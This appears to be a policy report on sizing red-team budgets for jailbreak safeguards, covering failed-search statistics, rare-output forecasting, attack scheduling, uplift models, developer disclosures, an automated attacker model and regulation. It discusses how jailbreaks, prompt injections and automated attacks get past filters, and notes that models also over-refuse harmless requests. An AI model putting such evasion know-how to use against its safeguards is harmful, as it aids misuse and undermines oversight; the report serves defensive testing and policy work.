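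Differences in skill cause larger errors. Suppose ordinary people can never break the model, and the 1 in 100 who are specialists find a jailbreak once per 100 hours on average. If a randomly chosen crowd spends 1,700 hours, only about 17 of them will be specialist work, and the crowd will find nothing 84 per cent of the time. When that happens, the formula puts any attacker's chance of success in 100 hours at no more than 16 per cent, but a specialist's chance would be 63 per cent. Something like this seems to have happened with one of Anthropic's intermediate designs, which outside experts broke after the bounty hunters had failed.

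The result applies only to the version of the safeguards that the team tested. Ten people working full time would need more than two and a half years to complete 57,000 hours, and developers now replace their leading models within months. The developer's fixes may make the next version harder to break, so old results would understate its strength. A newly published attack method can also suddenly make a version easier to break.

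### Allowing for the red team's advantages and handicaps

If a tester finds as much in one hour as the attacker finds in *k* hours, the red team can divide the hours it needs by *k*. If *k* is 5, the 57,000 hours become 11,400. Nobody has published a good estimate of *k*. A developer could estimate it roughly by giving specialists and ordinary customers the same task on an older, weaker model and comparing their times. Against a state that employs full-time specialists, *k* may be below 1.

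Inside knowledge and better tools raise *k*. Freedom from bans is harder to express as a ratio, because its value depends on how many flagged requests an attack generates. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest measuring it separately. In their main test, the developer lets testers keep their accounts but tells them each time they would have been banned, and adds a time penalty to their score. A different red team works out how long it takes to replace an account. Experts estimate the effect of methods that testers can't legally try, such as using stolen accounts. If a tester broke the model in 30 hours and would have lost six accounts, and each takes two hours to replace, the attacker's time is 42 hours.

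The method works best for attackers who need few accounts. For the automated attack priced earlier, bans cost far more than queries, so the result would depend mostly on a separate test of account checks.

The main handicaps are a short window and a small team. To fit 11,400 hours into four working weeks, a developer would need about 71 full-time testers. With a *k* of 1, it would need 356 for the 57,000 hours. Clymer and colleagues propose making up for the short window by continuing to test after launch, when the team can spend months on one idea and search the internet for jailbreaks, as attackers would. They also want testers to have a cash budget for buying jailbreaks on black markets, and to know at least as much about the safeguards as the public will. A developer that plans to publish a description of its filters should show it to the red team first.

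Testers also need a reason to succeed. Clymer and colleagues propose a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk a tester uncovers. They would exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer, because shareholders gain if the model launches on time. They would also drop contractors who do much worse than the others, to stop the rest from getting bored. But a tester who fears being dropped may avoid the long, unpromising searches that a patient attacker would make.

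### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The 3 ÷ *T* limit uses only the fact that every attempt failed and ignores how close each one came. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses that information. A model's answers vary from one try to the next, so a request it refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a request gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability. They measure it for a small set of requests and forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

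They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar rare events, the highest scores should then follow a simple pattern. If *Q*(*n*) is the score that only 1 request in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

log(1 ÷ *n*) = *a* × *Q*(*n*) + *b*

Jones and colleagues estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger values of *n*. Along this line, each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by the same proportion.

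Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the elicitation probability is 1 in a million for the top 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for the top 1 in 1,000. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be 2.67 at 10,000 requests, and the worst of them should get a harmful answer about once in 460 tries. The worst of 100,000 requests should get one about once in 60 tries. An attacker who found that request and sent it 100 times would succeed about 81 per cent of the time. Yet a developer who sent each of the 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer.

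Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests written by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusals, which produced 100,000 for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from up to 1,000 requests and compared them with what happened on as many as 90,000. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Over a wider range of settings, 72 per cent of forecasts were that accurate. The forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical requests.

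A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the average error across the wider range was larger still, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72 per cent within a factor of ten cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by an average of at least three and a half orders of magnitude. Many of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. In most of the tests, Jones and colleagues also measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes less computation than the chance of any useful answer. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled complete answers and correctly predicted, 75 per cent of the time, whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

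The method requires the later requests to come from the same source as the test requests, so it doesn't cover attackers who change their approach after each refusal. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also never tested a forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond its data. A developer can use the method to find out whether a weakness will emerge as ordinary traffic grows, or whether an attacker who repeats a fixed set of tricks will eventually get through, but a low forecast gives little assurance against a skilled attacker who adapts.

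*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a related forecast that uses a more efficient way to estimate each request's risk. If a share *F* of requests have a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds it is 1 − *F*^*n*. For example, when 1 request in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, a set of 5,000 has a 99.3 per cent chance of containing at least one that does. The researchers worded 309 requests 25 ways each and used 30 per cent of the 7,725 wordings to forecast the risk of the other 70 per cent. They report that the forecast worked, but it extrapolated to a set only about twice the size of its data, compared with a hundred times in the best-known result from Jones and colleagues. If the researchers divided the wordings at random, nearly every request would have appeared in both parts, which makes forecasting easier.

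### Spending a fixed number of attempts

A red team with a fixed budget also has to decide which attacks to try first. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) measures how much the order matters when testers have 30 published attacks and can make only five attempts per harmful request. It compares four ways of choosing the order. The first sorts the attacks by past success rate. The second has a language model choose, using past success rates and descriptions of the attacks. The third starts from the past success rates and updates them after each request. The fourth combines the language model's choice with these updates.

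On GPT-5.2 with no added defence, trying attacks in order of past success worked on 77 per cent of requests within five attempts. When the researchers added a harmful-content filter, the same order worked on 19 per cent. The attack that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the seventh rose to first. Combining the language model's choice with updates raised the success rate under the filter to 35 per cent. A developer that kept its old list would have overestimated the filter's effectiveness, since the same number of attempts could succeed nearly twice as often.

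The order of attacks mattered even more when the testers had no past success rates. Testers who picked attacks at random broke 19 per cent of requests on undefended GPT-5.2, while those who learned from feedback alone broke 64 per cent.

Choosing attacks better did not always save money. On undefended GPT-5.2, the combined method used about 1,100 fewer attack tokens per request than sorting by past success, but the language model used about 11,900 tokens to choose the order. About nine-tenths of the language model's input was cached, which lowers the price but may not make up the difference. Learning from feedback without a language model saved about as many attack tokens and used none to choose the order, but it did worse than the combined method under all three added defences. The study used attacks that work on one request at a time and defences from published research, so its percentages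 don't carry over to universal jailbreaks or to developers' own filters.

Jones and colleagues considered a similar choice between a cheap model that writes weak attacks and one that writes better attacks but costs 10 to 100 times as much. They used a small trial of each to forecast which would be the better use of the remaining budget. The forecasts were right in 63 per cent of 223 cases, compared with 54 per cent for always making the more common choice. When one option was more than a hundred times better, they were right 79 per cent of the time. A short trial is therefore a reasonable guide only when the options are far apart, which is also when the choice matters most.

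### How the harm sets the budget

The 10 per cent chance in the first table was arbitrary. A developer that takes the harm into account would tolerate a much smaller chance for a weapon than for a fraud. When the tolerated chance is small, cutting it to a tenth multiplies the fruitless hours needed by about ten. Limiting the 200 casual attackers to a 0.1 per cent chance would take about 6 million hours, or $360 million at $60 an hour.

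Economists have a standard way to decide how much protection is worth buying. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a company that would lose *L* dollars if an attack succeeded, with a probability of *v* if the company does nothing more. Spending *z* dollars on security reduces the probability to *S*(*z*, *v*), and each further dollar reduces it by less than the last. The company should choose the *z* that maximises

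[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

which means spending until the next dollar saves only a dollar. For two broad classes of *S*, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best *z* is never more than 1 ÷ e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss *v* × *L*. It is usually much less.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) gives an example in which *S* is *v* ÷ (1 + *z*), with *z* in millions of dollars. A 20 per cent chance of losing $100 million is an expected loss of $20 million. The best budget is √20 − 1, or about $3.5 million, well below the ceiling of $7.4 million. That budget reduces the expected loss to about $4.5 million.

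When a language model is misused, most of the loss falls on people other than the developer. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of its investment model that replaces the company's own loss with everybody's. In the invented case of the criminal seller, victims lost $2 million a month, or $24 million a year. The 37 per cent ceiling on that loss is about $8.8 million, which would buy 147,000 hours of testing at $60 an hour. If the developer bears 1 per cent of the loss, through lawsuits and a damaged reputation, its own ceiling is $88,000, or about 1,500 hours. This gap is a reason for governments to set a minimum budget or pay for some of the testing. Both figures have to cover repairs too, because testing reduces the risk only if the developer fixes what it finds or holds the model back.

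The 37 per cent rule can fail for jailbreaks even when the losses are moderate, because it assumes that each dollar buys less protection than the last, and deterrence doesn't always work that way. Raising the cost of a jailbreak from $1,000 to $9,000 does nothing to stop a criminal who has $10,000 and expects to profit, but raising it to $11,000 stops him. If the whole improvement costs $9 million and prevents an expected loss of $10 million, it is worth buying even though it costs 90 per cent of the loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* cites work by Willemson and Hausken showing that the rule fails when its assumptions don't hold. Gordon and Loeb also assume that the number of attacks stays the same whatever the company spends, but jailbreakers move to weaker models.

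Gordon and Loeb state that they didn't intend their model for national or public assets or for losses that could be catastrophic, because it treats two risks with the same expected loss as equally bad. A 50 per cent chance of losing $10 million and a 1 in 200 chance of losing $1 billion both have an expected loss of $5 million, so both get a ceiling of about $1.8 million, though few people would regard them as equivalent. Carfora and Orlando, in *Application of the Gordon Loeb model to security investment metrics*, argue that maximising the expected net benefit isn't enough for sound decisions even in ordinary company security, and that managers should also consider worst cases.

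### From red-team hours to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues connect the red team's findings to harm more directly, using an example safety case, which is a structured argument that a system poses less risk than a stated threshold. Their attacker is a "novice" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The novice has up to three times the budget of RAND's lone professional but much less relevant experience.

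Each tester works through a set of harmful requests written by experts on the threat. The developer plots the number of requests answered against the time the tester spent getting past the safeguards, with partial credit for partly helpful answers. It combines these curves into an estimate of *E*(*r*), the time an attacker needs to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. Testers may take the requests in any order, while a real attacker needs particular answers at particular times, so the estimate errs toward understating the attacker's time.

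An "uplift model" then converts hours into harm. Its basic equation is

expected harm per year = *a* × *D* × average of *p*(*t*)

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful attempt, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attacker succeeds after working for *t* hours. The average is over how long different attackers are willing to keep going. The developer calculates this without the model and with it, and the difference is the uplift. (In the paper, the formula for the case without the model contains the success curve for the unguarded model, apparently by mistake.) If an attacker could make *Q* requests an hour to an unguarded model, he would finish *r* requests in *r* ÷ *Q* hours. Safeguards delay him, so he reaches the same point after *r* ÷ *Q* + *E*(*r*) hours.

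The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is one attempt a year, which would cause $1 billion of damage if it succeeded, and the attacker gives up after 1,000 hours of work. Without AI, each 100 hours adds 0.2 percentage points to his chance of success. With an unguarded model, each 100 hours adds 1 percentage point, and he makes one request every five hours.

| Situation | Equivalent hours with an unguarded model | Chance of success | Expected harm per year | Uplift |
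|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | None | 2% | $20 million | None |
| Model without safeguards | 1,000 | 10% | $100 million | $80 million |
| 5 hours to evade safeguards on each request | 500 | 5% | $50 million | $30 million |
| 15 hours to evade safeguards on each request | 250 | 2.5% | $25 million | $5 million |
| 100 hours to find one universal jailbreak | 900 | 9% | $90 million | $70 million |

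The model would stop helping the attacker if evasion took 20 hours per request, so the red team should aim to show that it takes at least that long. By the 3 ÷ *T* rule, 60 hours on a request without a success support the claim that evasion takes at least 20 hours on average. A universal jailbreak has to be found only once, so finding it would have to take 800 hours before the model stopped being useful to him.

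Jailbreaks also appear after launch, so Clymer and colleagues simulate the release of a universal jailbreak that the developer cannot fix. In their example, the risk takes three months to rise above the threshold, because attackers need time to use the model's help. A developer that promises to respond within one month, if necessary by restricting access, would act before then. The one-month limit is arbitrary, and the three-month delay depends on the numbers they chose. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't work for harm that an attacker can cause in a few days or with a few requests, and much cybercrime may be of that kind.

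Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. Experts have to supply the number of attempts, the damage and the success curves, and in the invented case doubling the number of attempts doubles the uplift, whatever the red team finds. A developer can choose cautious values throughout, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution amounts to "crying wolf" and burdens companies needlessly. The ranking of safeguards is more reliable than the dollar amounts, since every row of the table uses the same guesses about attempts and damage.

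### Which attacker should the red team plan for?

Planning for the median attacker has the advantage of realism. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Knight, Kritz and colleagues, 2025) argues that much academic red-teaming pursues the wrong problems, and that testers should start from what real attackers might do and from clear rules about what a product must not do. The paper comes from Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and testing. Most real attackers have modest means, and a red team that copies them can afford to test every new version. It will also notice common weaknesses that a team working on elaborate attacks might miss.

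A red-team budget based on the median attacker's hours can overlook most of the effort spent on attacks. If 99 people each spend 10 hours and one spends 2,000, the median is 10 hours, but two thirds of the effort comes from one person, who is also the most likely to succeed and perhaps to publish the method.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives the opposite advice in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*. It recommends "adversary simulation", in which testers imitate well-resourced, persistent and highly motivated attackers, to identify risks of catastrophic misuse. The case for doing so is strong, since one success is enough to cause the harm and capable attackers are the most likely to succeed. Taken literally, though, the advice means matching a state agency, which would take 5.7 million hours of fruitless testing even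 at the generous 10 per cent limit. A state weapons programme may also gain little from the model, because it already employs specialists, so a developer trying to stop it could block a great many honest requests and prevent very little harm.

A more workable target is the strongest attacker for whom the model makes a real difference. For weapons, that is probably an organised group without its own scientists. The novice in the safety case is weaker. He works alone, while the Boko Haram factions had AI units of five to twenty people, outside trainers and years to work. A developer using Clymer and colleagues' method could replace the novice with such a group, which would raise the evasion time the red team has to demonstrate.

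Planning for the whole population means adding up everyone's hours, as with the 200 casual attackers. This is the right approach wherever people publish what they find, but it quickly produces impossible budgets. A thousand hobbyists who each spend 50 hours put in 50,000 hours in total, five times as many as a criminal group. Limiting the chance that any of them succeeds to 10 per cent would take about 1.4 million hours of red-teaming without finding a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues make the same point about the size of the public, most of whom mean no harm but may share a universal jailbreak that an attacker then uses.

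A developer can't test for 1.4 million hours before a launch, but it can block published jailbreaks faster. If the hobbyists publish a new one every 60 days and the developer takes 30 days to block it, attackers have a working jailbreak half the time. If the developer blocks each one within a day, attackers have one less than 2 per cent of the time, and a project that needs months of help would be interrupted repeatedly. Some of the red team's budget should therefore pay for people who watch for published jailbreaks and test the fixes. This does nothing against a group that keeps its jailbreak secret, so for the most dangerous domains a developer still needs the long search by skilled testers before launch.

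## What budgets do developers and government testers use?

Developers publish some of their testing budgets in system cards, the reports on abilities and safety that accompany new models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one measured portion of the automated red-teaming for that model took about 200,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour on a graphics processor equivalent to Nvidia's A100). The figure covers only the computing Astra needed to answer the attacks and excludes the models that wrote them, so the full effort was larger.

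Renting 200,000 GPU-hours costs $200,000 to $400,000 at an assumed price of $1 to $2 an hour. This total is at least 20 times what RAND's lone professional can spend, but less than half the budget of a criminal group. The red team could also read the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal rules about what to block, which no outsider can do. OpenAI says this access made jailbreaks easier to find.

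### What OpenAI's testers found

The automated testing repeated known jailbreaks, varied them systematically and searched for new ones. The known cyber jailbreaks and their variations produced no successful attack on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working exploits. The search for new jailbreaks found some that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added mitigations.

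That search succeeded, so the calculation for searches that find nothing doesn't apply to all 200,000 hours. Only the testing after the last fix is evidence about the version customers use, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of it there was. If all 200,000 hours had found nothing, an attacker who spent $7,000 to $14,000 on the same kind of search, roughly a lone professional's budget, would have had at most a 10 per cent chance of success. Limiting a criminal group with $1 million to the same chance would take about $28 million of computing, unless the red team's inside knowledge made each dollar it spent as effective as at least 70 of the group's.

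Four private red-teaming firms also attacked the safeguards. OpenAI told them which stage had blocked each attempt, which ordinary customers don't learn. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Under those criteria, a jailbreak must get help that the policy forbids, and OpenAI then measures how much ability the model has lost. The card doesn't give the hours, number of attempts or dates, so it's unclear how much this result rules out. If each firm assigned two people for two weeks, they spent 640 hours, and their failure would imply that an attacker with 22 hours, little more than a weekend's work, has at most a 10 per cent chance of success. If each assigned ten people for eight weeks, they spent 12,800 hours, and the same limit would apply to an attacker with about 450 hours, a lone professional's whole budget.

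OpenAI's biology threat model covers novices who want a known pathogen and experts who want a new one, and it considers how the obstacles differ for lone attackers, non-state groups, state programmes and insiders. Its cybersecurity threat model covers both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations. OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any such model and that it wants finding one to take "considerable time and effort". It doesn't say publicly how much that is, although a more detailed internal report informed the decision to launch.

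For biology, OpenAI worries less about a single answer getting past its safeguards, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with several steps. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow the attacker down. Testing whether they do requires an estimate of the time an attacker loses on each answer, as in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. A count of GPU-hours doesn't provide that estimate.

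Attackers can get some answers without a jailbreak. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17.1 per cent needed no jailbreak, though SecureBio noted in its earlier test of Sol that such answers vary a lot in how risky they are. Astra also refused more harmless requests than Sol, allowing 95.3 per cent of them compared with 99 per cent.

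### Does the effort match the attacker?

Earlier disclosures give the hours people worked, which are easier to compare with an attacker's. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, described more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 outside testers. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered a prize for one universal jailbreak that worked on five biology questions. The prize was $25,000 and testing ran from 28 April to 27 July 2026, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026).

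The table lists these figures alongside the attackers in each developer's published policies or threat models. The last column assumes that testers put all their effort into one domain and found no universal jailbreak, and that a tester achieves as much in an hour as an attacker.

| Safeguards tested | Disclosed effort | Attacker the developer describes | Attacker held to a 10 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
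| GPT-6 Astra | 200,000 GPU-hours in one portion, plus four outside firms | From novices seeking a known pathogen to well-resourced hackers | One who spends $7,000–$14,000 on computing |
| GPT-5.5 | $25,000 prize, 91 days | Novice seeking a known biological threat | Depends on the hours entrants worked |
| GPT-5 | Over 5,000 hours, over 400 testers | Novice seeking a known biological or chemical threat | One who works about 176 hours |
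| Anthropic's final filter design | 1,736 hours, 198,000 queries, top reward of up to $35,000 | Someone with roughly an undergraduate science degree | One who works about 61 hours |
| Gemini 3 | Improvement over earlier models, with no absolute rates for prompt injection | "Low-resourced actor" who might cause mass casualties | Not calculable from relative improvements |

The Anthropic and Google rows are too old to show what either company did for its newest models. Anthropic published its figures in January 2026, months before it released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google has since replaced Gemini 3 with Gemini 4 Argon.

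On these numbers, the human testing was about enough for attackers who work alone, but not for an organised group. The 61 hours cover RAND's amateur, and the 176 hours fall in the middle of its range for a lone professional. Five people working full time for six months put in 5,200 hours, and limiting them to a 10 per cent chance of success would take about 148,000 hours of testing without a success. Even if each tester's hour were as productive as five of the group's, it would take almost 30,000 hours, six times the total for GPT-5. The novices whom OpenAI and Anthropic describe might well belong to such a group, as the Boko Haram fighters did.

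The GPT-5 figure is also weaker than it looks, because the average tester worked only 12.5 hours, while the bounty hunters who broke Anthropic's filters needed 27 to 100 hours.

The size of the GPT-5.5 prize doesn't measure how much effort entrants made. At $60 an hour, $25,000 pays for about 417 hours, but only the first person to find a full universal jailbreak won it, with smaller awards for partial results. If 20 equally skilled people entered and one was sure to win, each could expect $1,250 on average, or about 21 hours' pay. OpenAI also restricted the contest to experienced researchers and to Codex Desktop, its programming app. An attacker could use the ChatGPT website instead, where the safeguards may work differently.

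Government testers can learn a lot from a much smaller budget when their attack succeeds. UK AISI's seven-hour jailbreak showed that a specialist could break that system within a working day, and its automated attack on Anthropic's filters cost about $330 in fees. A failed search of the same size would have shown almost nothing. When a developer has little time before a launch, it may therefore be better to start with a few days from the strongest available testers than with thousands of hours from a crowd.

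Developers spend money on safeguards besides testing. In a risk report, Anthropic lists its bounty programme for chemical and biological misuse beside real-time filters, offline monitoring, access controls, threat intelligence and rapid response. Some bounties also cover threats other than misuse by customers. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran its first live bounty on prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for somebody else. It lasted one week, and the hours spent on it aren't evidence of how well the model resists a customer who wants help with a weapon.

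Developers can also change what counts as a jailbreak between versions. Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Someone who wanted that help may have needed to jailbreak Fable 5 but can ask Fable 5.1 directly. The change may be sensible, since security staff need the same help, but it means tests of the two models don't measure quite the same thing.

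### Success rates at 1, 10 or 100 attempts

Many system cards report how often attacks succeed within a fixed number of attempts. Gray Swan tested Astra against 1,810 prompt injections selected from its public competitions. It estimated that attackers would succeed within 15 attempts in 8.5 per cent of scenarios on average, compared with 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's automated jailbreak used 660,000 queries, which is 44,000 times as many attempts. Whether Astra's result is reassuring against an attacker with that budget depends on why 15 attempts failed in the other 91.5 per cent of scenarios.

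The table shows three invented models that all have an attack success rate of 8.5 per cent at 15 attempts. On model A, each attempt has the same small chance of success in every scenario. On model B, each attempt has about a 12 per cent chance of success in 10 per cent of scenarios and no chance in the rest. On model C, the first attempt always succeeds in 8.5 per cent of scenarios, and no attempt ever succeeds in the rest.

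| Attempts | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 7.2% | 8.5% |
| 15 | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 45% | 10% | 8.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 10% | 8.5% |

Testing at one attempt and at ten separates model C from the others. Models A and B are hard to tell apart at ten attempts, particularly in a noisy test, but at 1,000 attempts A is almost always broken, while B is broken no more often than at 100. A developer that stops at 15 attempts can't know which of the two it has. Testing at 100 attempts would distinguish them, but would still miss an attack that works once in 50,000 tries.

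OpenAI also reports the average share of queries in which Astra resisted its automated prompt injections. That share rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, so failures fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent of queries. If each query were independent, an attacker would reach an even chance of success after about 18 queries at the old rate and about 330 at the new one. Sending 330 queries is a big obstacle for someone typing by hand but a very small one for a program that sends thousands.

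Fixed attacks are weaker evidence than adaptive ones at any number of attempts. Gray Swan had collected its 1,810 attacks by April 2026, before Astra's release, so nobody had tailored them to it. OpenAI separately tested Astra against automated attackers that adjust to the model's answers over several messages. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts, and plots the success rate as *n* grows. This curve is more useful than a single rate because it shows whether the success rate is still falling at the end of the budget.

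Even a full curve is based on a new search for each request. For an attacker with thousands of attempts, the relevant measure is how many it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

### Automated red-teaming and GPT-Red

OpenAI calls human red-teaming a bottleneck because it doesn't scale as models improve. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a model that attacks other OpenAI models so that the company can find and fix their weaknesses before releasing them widely. The attacking model practised against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. Its training used about as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. The researchers call it the largest documented safety training run.

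GPT-Red reliably broke OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5 and found more successful attacks than human red-teamers. ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios, against 13 per cent for human red-teamers. ThreatCluster is a news aggregator, so the exact numbers need some caution. The ratio of about 6.5 compares success rates, so it doesn't measure how many human hours an hour of GPT-Red replaces.

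OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and continued the approach with Astra. To test resistance to jailbreaks, it sent several models prompts written by GPT-Red and similar attackers, with the outer filters switched off. Half the prompts in each category came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had not used in training. The table shows the share of attacks that each model refused.

| Type of attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
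|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

Part of the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra comes from the test's design, because OpenAI had the attackers write prompts that would beat its earlier models. The differences within the GPT-6 family are more informative. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, let through about ten times as many of the severe biology attacks as Astra, and OpenAI treats both as highly capable in biology. An attacker seeking biological help may therefore prefer Sol, but would still have to get past its filters.

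OpenAI says it also used intensive automated red-teaming to improve GPT-5.6's filters, extending them to cover more of the universal jailbreaks the testing had found. It notes that more efficient attackers such as GPT-Red let it test more effectively with the same computing, which complicates comparisons of testing budgets. For example, 200,000 GPU-hours of testing in 2026 may be far more effective than the same amount a year earlier.

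Wallace and colleagues expect a cycle in which each more robust model helps train a stronger attacker, which in turn helps train the next model. One risk is that the attackers and models become very good against each other in ways that don't carry over to outside attacks. OpenAI guards against this by keeping some attackers out of training and by hiring outside firms, and Astra did well against both. But outsiders also have automated tools. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* ran its attacks on two Claude models with HackAgent, an open-source toolkit that anyone can download. Criminals who can't afford to train an attacker like GPT-Red can start from a tool like that.

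### A proposed floor: the Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published its AI Security Leaderboard with a proposed industry-wide minimum, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Timm and colleagues argue that setting a lowest acceptable level of security is much easier than deciding how secure a model must be, which is difficult because attackers vary and look for the weakest link. Under version 1.0, a developer should use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily found jailbreak using a listed public technique can reliably elicit practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

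Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in the July test, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed. Failure is strong evidence of weak safeguards, because it means someone can break the model with techniques that other developers already block. Timm and colleagues recommend that developers monitor the model's reasoning and internal signals, filter inputs and outputs independently, train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and test combinations of jailbreaks. They say developers can meet the standard with publicly described defences. But they think the strongest safeguards took more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, so a developer that starts late probably can't catch up within one release.

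Passing is much weaker evidence. Timm and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee a secure model, because the standard omits some jailbreak methods, some kinds of harm and every failure other than misuse. The most important omission is adaptive attacks, which they left for a later version.

Some of the test conditions also favour the models. Timm and colleagues ran their final checks at high reasoning settings, which generally make a model harder to jailbreak, but an attacker can choose a lower setting. They sent their requests, some of which included images, directly to the models as chat messages, so the results don't cover models that use software tools on their own. A jailbreak that worked on 53 of the 72 requests in a domain would fall just short of the threshold for a universal jailbreak, but an attacker would still get answers to 74 per cent of them.

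As a minimum requirement, the standard is cheap to check. FAR.AI's random search cost about $5,000 or less in fees on each of the two weaker models, an amount any leading developer or government could afford for every release. But the standard's wording needs to be more precise before a regulator could enforce it. "Reasonable" and "easily found" are open to dispute, and a developer could train its model on the listed techniques without making it any harder to break with others. FAR.AI plans to revise the list as attacks and defences change, which would help with the second problem.

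### What laws and codes require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't specify how much. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. The Code calls for evaluators to have adequate staff and computing, and to match the effort that realistic misusers would put into getting the most out of a model. It suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

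Twenty working days is 160 hours for one person, or 1,600 hours for ten testers. If ten testers found nothing in that time, an attacker with 56 hours would have at most a 10 per cent chance of success. So a developer could meet the suggested time and still learn little about anyone more persistent than a hobbyist. The requirement to match realistic misusers could demand far more testing, but the code doesn't set a budget for those misusers. It is more specific about theft, where companies must state which kinds of attacker their security should stop, including insiders as well as outsiders who don't work for a state.

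Signing the code hasn't guaranteed strong safeguards. xAI signed the code's safety and security chapter in 2025, and a year later its Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to jailbreak of the four main models FAR.AI tested, in every domain except biology.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to summarise their assessments when they release a new model, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It doesn't specify how many red-team hours or queries are required, or describe the attacker that safeguards must withstand. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach.

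California's law could still make a budget binding, because the state can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework. If a developer promised 5,000 hours of testing by people who each work at least 100 hours, it would have to deliver them. But a promise of only "rigorous testing" would be much harder to enforce, so the law gives developers a reason to leave numbers out of their frameworks.
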